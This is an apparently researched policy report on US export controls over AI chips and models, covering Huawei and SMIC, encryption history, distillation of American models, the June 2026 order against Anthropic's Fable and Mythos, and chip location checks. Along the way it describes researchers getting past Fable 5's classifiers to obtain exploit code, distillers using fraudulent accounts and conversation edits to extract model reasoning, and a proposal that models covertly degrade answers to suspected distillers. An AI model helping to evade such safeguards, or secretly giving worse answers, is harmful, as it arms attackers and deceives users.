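Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs and can in theory reach about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, compared with about 180 for a 72-chip Nvidia Blackwell system. Tom's Hardware reports that the Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power, so each operation takes more than twice the energy. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

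Huawei's next system will connect up to 8,192 chips, but that number is not directly comparable with Nvidia's 72. In Nvidia's system, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all are sending at once. Huawei's system has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups, and data for a distant chip has to share links that may be congested. Software can reduce the problem by assigning tasks that exchange the most data to nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

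### Training models on Chinese chips

Software is also the main reason Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

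Running a finished model is easier than training one, because it needs less coordination between chips. DeepSeek uses Ascend chips to run its R1 and V4 models, while iFlytek, SenseTime and China Mobile use them for training, according to the consultancy ChoZan's *Huawei AI Chips*. Those three companies' models are not usually ranked among China's best. Alibaba and ByteDance, as already described, have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. As more developers use Ascend, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, so this part of the gap could close fastest.

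### Have the controls held China back or built its industry?

Much of the case that export controls hold China back rests on Epoch AI's figures. If Huawei keeps to its published plans, its first chip to come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 will be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations has also argued that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up, citing DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100.

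The export controls seem to have set Huawei back about five years in chip manufacturing. In 2019, TSMC made the first Ascend 910 for Huawei on one of its newest processes. In 2026, Huawei's best AI chips are made on a process about as dense as one TSMC introduced in 2020. Without the controls, Huawei could presumably have kept buying from TSMC, as Nvidia does. This history is better evidence of the controls' effect than SMIC's lag behind TSMC, because SMIC was already years behind when the controls began.

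Critics of the controls point to Chinese chipmakers' sales. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In August SMIC reported its first $3 billion quarter, with net profit nearly triple the figure a year earlier. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes these results partly to US sanctions, which gave SMIC a captive market. Revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The article, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites observers who think the move to domestic chips is irreversible whatever Washington does.

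SMIC's revenue is a poor guide to its output of AI processors, however. Its total capacity in the second quarter was equivalent to about 1.1 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to AnySilicon, or about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. Even if 60,000 of those were for 7 nanometres and below, they would be an eighth of the total. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the unexpectedly strong third quarter to power, memory and controller chips for AI systems, which are mostly simpler than AI processors. Higher prices also helped, and a shortage can raise a supplier's profits while leaving its customers worse off.

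Chinese companies buy domestic chips partly because of US controls, but also because Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200 and heavily subsidises its chip industry. *Marginalizing Europe* (Weber and Laha, 2026) cites an OECD study of industrial support across sectors, which found that subsidies made up 8 percent of Chinese companies' revenue in 2024, twice the share in European OECD countries. Weber and Laha credit this support with helping to create CXMT.

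The two sides are partly describing different controls. The ban on Nvidia's best chips brought Huawei customers, while the controls on foundries, lithography and HBM limit how many chips it can deliver to them. So far the second effect looks much larger, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

That could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. By then the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will limit it more than memory supply does, so the controls on lithography and foundries will matter more than the control on HBM. Even under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia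 to make in 2028. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would still bring it to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output, and would cost several hundred billion dollars at the price the Shenzhen broker quoted.

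## AI models: encryption as a precedent, copying through queries, and the June 2026 order

Huawei needs foreign memory because someone has to manufacture every stack, but anyone with one copy of a program can make a million more at almost no cost. The US government spent years trying to control exports of encryption software. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after the government restricted two AI models in June 2026, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus pointed out that earlier attempts of this kind had generally failed.

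### Encryption software as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. They could easily get permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. An eavesdropper can break 40-bit encryption by trying about a trillion keys at most. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 128-bit encryption has 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

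By then strong encryption had already spread abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and users soon shared it overseas through the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Export rules required a licence to send source code (the instructions a programmer writes) abroad on a disk, but they exempted printed books. So in 1997 PGP's supporters legally took more than 6,000 printed pages of its source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program.

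Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 to challenge the rules after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of three appeal judges upheld the result by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place, so the case did not settle the question, although people often cite it as having done so. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

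In June 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues published a survey of foreign encryption products. They found 805 products from 35 countries, and at least 167 of the products used strong encryption. Their survey partner belonged to the company that then owned PGP and stood to gain from looser rules, but anyone could check whether the products existed. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption export controls, let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review and let people publish source code online if they notified officials.

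While they lasted, the controls made weak encryption common in ordinary software, because many companies did not want to maintain two versions. Intelligence agencies presumably read more messages as a result, although foreigners who wanted strong encryption could still get it. The weak versions outlived the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys.

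### How AI models differ from encryption software

PGP was especially hard to control because it ran on a home computer and used published mathematics. A foreign user needed only one copy. The weights of an AI model are just as easy to copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

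But a leading model's weights are of little use without expensive chips to run them, and only a few companies can afford to train such a model. Most users also never receive a copy of the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, which return answers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The servers are a kind of chokepoint, because the developer can refuse a request or close an account, but it cannot easily stop a customer from keeping the answers.

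### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers a question *x* with a text made up of tokens (words or parts of words) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The student becomes more likely to produce similar answers, including to questions it has not seen. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible token, which contain much more information. An outsider usually gets only the text.

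Even a small number of one model's answers can help train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

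Developers can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, where the student tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The teacher can score the attempts or create the tasks. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it may find methods that don't appear in the teacher's outputs, but the developer needs enough chips to run all those attempts.

Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. It transfers the skills that the questions cover, and it works best when the student model is already good enough to learn from the answers. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely on it too much could be left waiting for other companies' breakthroughs, as the Soviet engineers who copied IBM were.

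### The accusations against Chinese developers

The most detailed account of copying through queries is *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The company accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission.

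| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
| US security agencies, September 2026 | These four companies, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |

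*Sources: Anthropic; Uren; NSA, CISA and FBI.*

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the February total and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent, though DeepSeek is by far the best known of the three. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic was still monitoring MiniMax when it released a new Claude model, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer or to grade answers against a marking scheme.

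OpenAI sent a memo on the subject to a House committee the same month, according to Mahmood's testimony to Congress. In September it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. It also said that such attempts had increased over the previous year, according to Just Security.

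The US government has since gone further than the companies. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese developers, called distillation the core of their strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some details in that advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, and Anthropic released one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only in September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of every detail.

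### Resold access

Chinese developers reach American models largely through resellers. A reseller holds many accounts with the American companies, uses them to pass on its customers' requests and returns the answers, so the American company does not see who the customers are. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing requests for distillation with ordinary ones. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it, much as Richard Müller's companies replaced one another in the Cold War.

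Most of the resellers' customers may have no interest in distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), which draws on Zilan Qian's profile of the trade, lists students, professors, programmers and hobbyists among them. They pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because some cheat customers by substituting a weaker model, and partly because they sell records of the requests and answers to Chinese developers. Developers can therefore buy training data without querying the models themselves. Uren concludes that the trade is too lucrative for the US government to dismantle without stopping everyone from using the models.

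In October 2026 Anthropic said it had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the text a model writes while working out an answer, and that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of it (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that one of the changes stops users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which had helped them extract the reasoning. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Even a small remainder could still be valuable. A hundredth of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would be 288,000, almost twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

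The security agencies also suggest that a company subtly alter its model's answers when it suspects distillation. This would make the data less useful to a competitor, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing it.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. DeepSeek's researchers had addressed the earlier suspicions about R1 in 2025, when the journal *Nature* published their paper. They told its reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages in its training data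 would have included some text written by AI. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its research.

The American companies are right that using false accounts breaks their terms. But AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is not illegal. It does not obviously break export law either, since US rules have not usually treated a model's answers as exports.

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and gave as much weight to engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The quantities are consistent with both views. If each exchange in Anthropic's February account had produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 33 billion, or 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to have replaced the first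 stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge. But a few billion good tokens could make a large difference in the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted these skills.

Cases where access has become harder provide better evidence. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests distillation mattered to Z.AI. On 23 November, however, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an older and much smaller model, and said that a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size. According to the same article, Moonshot was mainly worried about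 losing rented chips abroad, which it expected to double the time between major releases to a year or more.

The accusers have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap Chinese models, and in June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic also supports chip export controls, and argues that people who cite Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed overlook how much of those models' ability came from American ones. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. That is true of reinforcement learning but much less so of training on a few million saved answers, which takes little computing power compared with building the original model.

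Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as defences improve, according to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026). The government has done little else to penalise distillation. In June it planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid angering Beijing, Uren reports. Zhou found in October that it had still listed nobody over distillation. Z.AI was already on the list. This restricts what American companies may ship to it, but evidently did not stop it from using their models through others. Congress had still not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to.

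### Published and stolen weights

Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models without asking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies widely use such models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committee compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. Models are harder to find than network equipment because a company can change them, rename them and build them into other products.

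Users can remove the safeguards from a published model, and the committee reports that doing so with Z.AI's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In September 2026 an American developer judged that this model could build complete tools for attacking software about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee wants more American open models and better tracking of Chinese ones, and it uses its comparison with Huawei to argue for both. An export control on an American model can withhold a particular ability from foreigners only until someone else publishes a model that has it. The 1999 survey found that this had already happened with encryption, and in AI the delay seems to be months for at least some cyber skills.

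Theft would give a competitor the whole model without the need to distil it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. That case concerned Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres rather than a model's weights. Serving a stolen model to many users would still require many chips, but a small group could do a good deal of harm with a few servers.

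### The control on weights that never applied

The Biden administration tried to prevent theft and unlicensed transfers with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The entry excluded models whose developers had published the weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, since foreigners could already obtain a more powerful model. The rule also extended US jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad with American chips.

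The threshold measured how much computing went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A distilled model can gain some of its teacher's skills with far less computing, so it could fall below the threshold. The entry also covered only the weights. A foreign customer who sent questions to the model on an American server did not receive the weights, and so needed no licence.

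Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, but the government abandoned the rule two days earlier. The entry stayed on the books, although some later accounts say that President Trump rescinded the rule at once. BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The entry remained until the November rule on rented chips removed it. Officials never enforced the licence requirement, so the episode provides no evidence on whether such a control would work.

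### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the government restricted access to a model directly. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests they classify as dangerous.

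Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

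At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, and it covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

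On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Tech Policy Press noted that this did little to answer the larger questions about using export controls this way. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

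Whether the flaw justified the order depends on whether other models could do the same thing. Anthropic tested eight, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says that all of them could write the same demonstration. If so, the order did not keep that technique from foreigners. Sacks described the flaw as much more serious, saying it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the flaw down, but the government has not published evidence for Sacks's claim. Officials may also have worried that a narrow way around the safeguards would lead to a broader one, which would have exposed abilities that Kimi K2.7 did not have.

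### Is access to a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence, without first issuing a public rule. BIS had regularly used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

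The second ground fits badly because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's own researchers. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent", though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

A more general difficulty is that a user of Fable never receives the model. US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country only when the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt and reading an answer does not release the weights or the source code. BIS took a similar view in its earlier opinions on cloud computing, and the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that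 many lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

The government's best reply may be distillation, in which a competitor rebuilds part of a model from its answers. If this is possible, access to the model arguably transfers some of the technology. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The rules still exclude object code from this kind of export, so the possibility of laborious reconstruction has not been enough to trigger them in the past. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the security agencies now say that developers are distilling models on an industrial scale.

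*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, under which individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use something on the control list, such as tools for cyberattacks. This theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them, which the two sides disputed. The letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

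A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the order a week later, before the court ruled.

### Criticism of the order

Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, found it absurd to allow exports of advanced chips to China while barring the British from using an American model. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the order would push Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

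Some critics suspected a motive other than security. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Girnus partly blamed Anthropic, which had promoted its models by stressing how dangerous they were. In Girnus's view, the company should not have been surprised when the government believed it.

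The order was much more effective than the encryption controls. Investigators spent three years on Zimmermann while PGP spread, but Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide within hours because every copy users relied on ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. The order was also far too broad for its purpose. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it could not refuse only those users, as a chip exporter can refuse individual customers. Resellers exploit the same difficulty in identifying users when they pass Chinese developers off as ordinary customers.

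The shutdown did not keep Fable's abilities from Chinese developers for long. The security agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which had drawn BIS's attention by August. Moonshot must have collected the data either in the three days before the order or in the weeks after the government lifted it.

Since June the government has relied mainly on cooperation. A 2 June executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to work with officials before releasing powerful models, and Anthropic has promised officials earlier access for testing. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. No entry on the control list now covers model weights, but BIS can still send another "is informed" letter at any time. These letters are confidential, so the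 public may learn of one only if the recipient has to switch something off.

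## Measures against chip diversion: location checks, audits and partner countries' permits

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. Nvidia has no such control over a chip it has sold, and BIS normally cannot tell when a buyer moves the chip to another country. Most proposals against diversion are meant to give officials that information, either from the chip itself or through in-person inspections.

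### How a location check works

The most widely proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Each advanced AI chip already contains its own secret cryptographic key. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a signed message containing a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance. The server records how long the reply took.

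Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and return, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,000 kilometres. That figure holds only if the signal travelled through fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light, so a chip with a radio link could be more than 1,000 kilometres away and still reply in time.

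Whether a chip's reply time can show that it is outside China depends on where the server is. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there could rule out China only if the reply took less than a millisecond, and ordinary internet delays can exceed that even within one city.

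Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area where a chip could be. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision at between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. GPS is accurate to a few metres but easy to spoof with equipment that costs about $200. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS signals also often fail to get through data centre walls.

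The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. If an eight-chip AI server costs $300,000, the landmark servers would cost as much each year as about 8 to 42 AI servers.

### What the reply time proves

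A fast enough reply proves that the key is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a congested network or an indirect cable route can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be.

In practice, operators would often have to estimate distance from typical internet delays, and those estimates are easier to manipulate. A smuggler could lease dark fibre, a private cable with no other traffic on it, so that a distant chip responds as quickly as a nearby one normally would. An attacker who took control of a landmark server could falsify the response times directly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip should be.

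In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could also extract its key. A small device in Malaysia could then use the key to respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each chip by measurable differences in its hardware. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

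The simplest way to evade a location check is to keep the chip from responding. A chip cannot respond from a crate or from a data centre cut off from the internet. A missing response is useful evidence only if officials know which chips should be responding and someone follows up. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that current schemes only report whether a chip is inside the permitted area and leave enforcement to exporters, regulators or inspectors. With a registry, investigators could have checked early on how many of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors were responding from Southeast Asia, and then visited the sites of those that were not.

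A location check also does not show who is using a chip. The result for a chip in Johor is the same whether its user is a Malaysian bank or a company in Shanghai.

### Nvidia's software and the objections to tracking

Nvidia has built much of what a location check needs. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Honest customers could use such software to show where their chips are, but it would not locate smuggled chips because smugglers would not install it.

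In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements in a bill then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

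Nvidia's own software and an earlier working prototype on H100s make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. It is fairer to object that nobody has run such a system on millions of chips while some of their owners were trying to defeat it. No government yet requires one either, so there is no evidence that location checks have changed where chips go.

In 2025, Chinese officials questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure, apparently in part because of proposals to track them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no "kill switches" (ways to disable them remotely). A location check needs neither, and it does not expose the data on the chip.

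Still, foreign buyers have some reason to worry that a US official could one day switch off their data centres. IAPS lists disabling or slowing chips in restricted places as a possible later use of location data. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

### The three chip measures in the defence bill

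The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets US defence policy, and Congress nearly always passes it. Negotiators released their text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December 2026, combining a version that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported on 16 June with one that the House passed on 22 July. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

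| Measure | Problem it addresses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Officials can loosen chip limits by changing licensing policy | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips; ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Sellers and officials lose track of chips after export | Require businesses to track their chips |
| MATCH Act | Allied companies sell China chipmaking machines that US companies may not | Push allies to restrict more of these sales |

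*Source: Shepardson and Freifeld.*

The AI Overwatch Act partly responds to decisions like BIS's January 2026 change to its review policy, which opened the way for H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42 to 2 that month, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that published a letter supporting all three measures. The Blackwell ban would change little at first, since BIS already presumes it will refuse such sales. But for a year and a half, it would stop the administration from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks.

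Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, says negotiators softened the MATCH Act. He thinks the bill would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important chipmaking tools that China can now buy. He says it would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has done this by regulation since November, but a later administration could drop a regulation as easily as the current one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

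In July, when senators moved to add the three measures to the bill, China's government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Tracking or audits

The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require location checks. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods and use different ones for different regions and companies. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks through landmark servers, and any other method the department finds reliable. The December text may differ in detail.

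The choice of method matters because each suits a different kind of owner. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad can credibly account for its chips. Under Huizenga's version, the company's word would be enough only if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A small Malaysian operator could not meet that test, so it would probably face audits or location checks.

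Huizenga also ruled out directing the department to require stronger measures: kill switches, physical changes to hardware, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. The department could waive the requirements in his text if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and it met further conditions, including giving Congress 30 days' notice.

Huizenga's timetable gives the department long deadlines. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026 with that timetable intact, the department would have to report to Congress in July 2027, propose rules in September and require some kind of check by December 2027. It would have until December 2028 to study better methods, then another two years to impose them. The bill's first version, in May 2025, allowed only 180 days to require a basic check.

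Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises both the delay and the word "periodic". A company that knows when auditors are coming can move or borrow equipment before they arrive, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits. Such deception is a serious concern, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training and was reading the March version, but Huizenga's June text kept the word. "Periodic" would still allow the department to order surprise visits, so the strength of the audits depends heavily on the rules it writes.

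Huizenga's June text was also weaker than the March version in a way that Rehman did not discuss. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Huizenga's text said only that the rule "may include" this duty, and without it a company could find chips missing and tell nobody.

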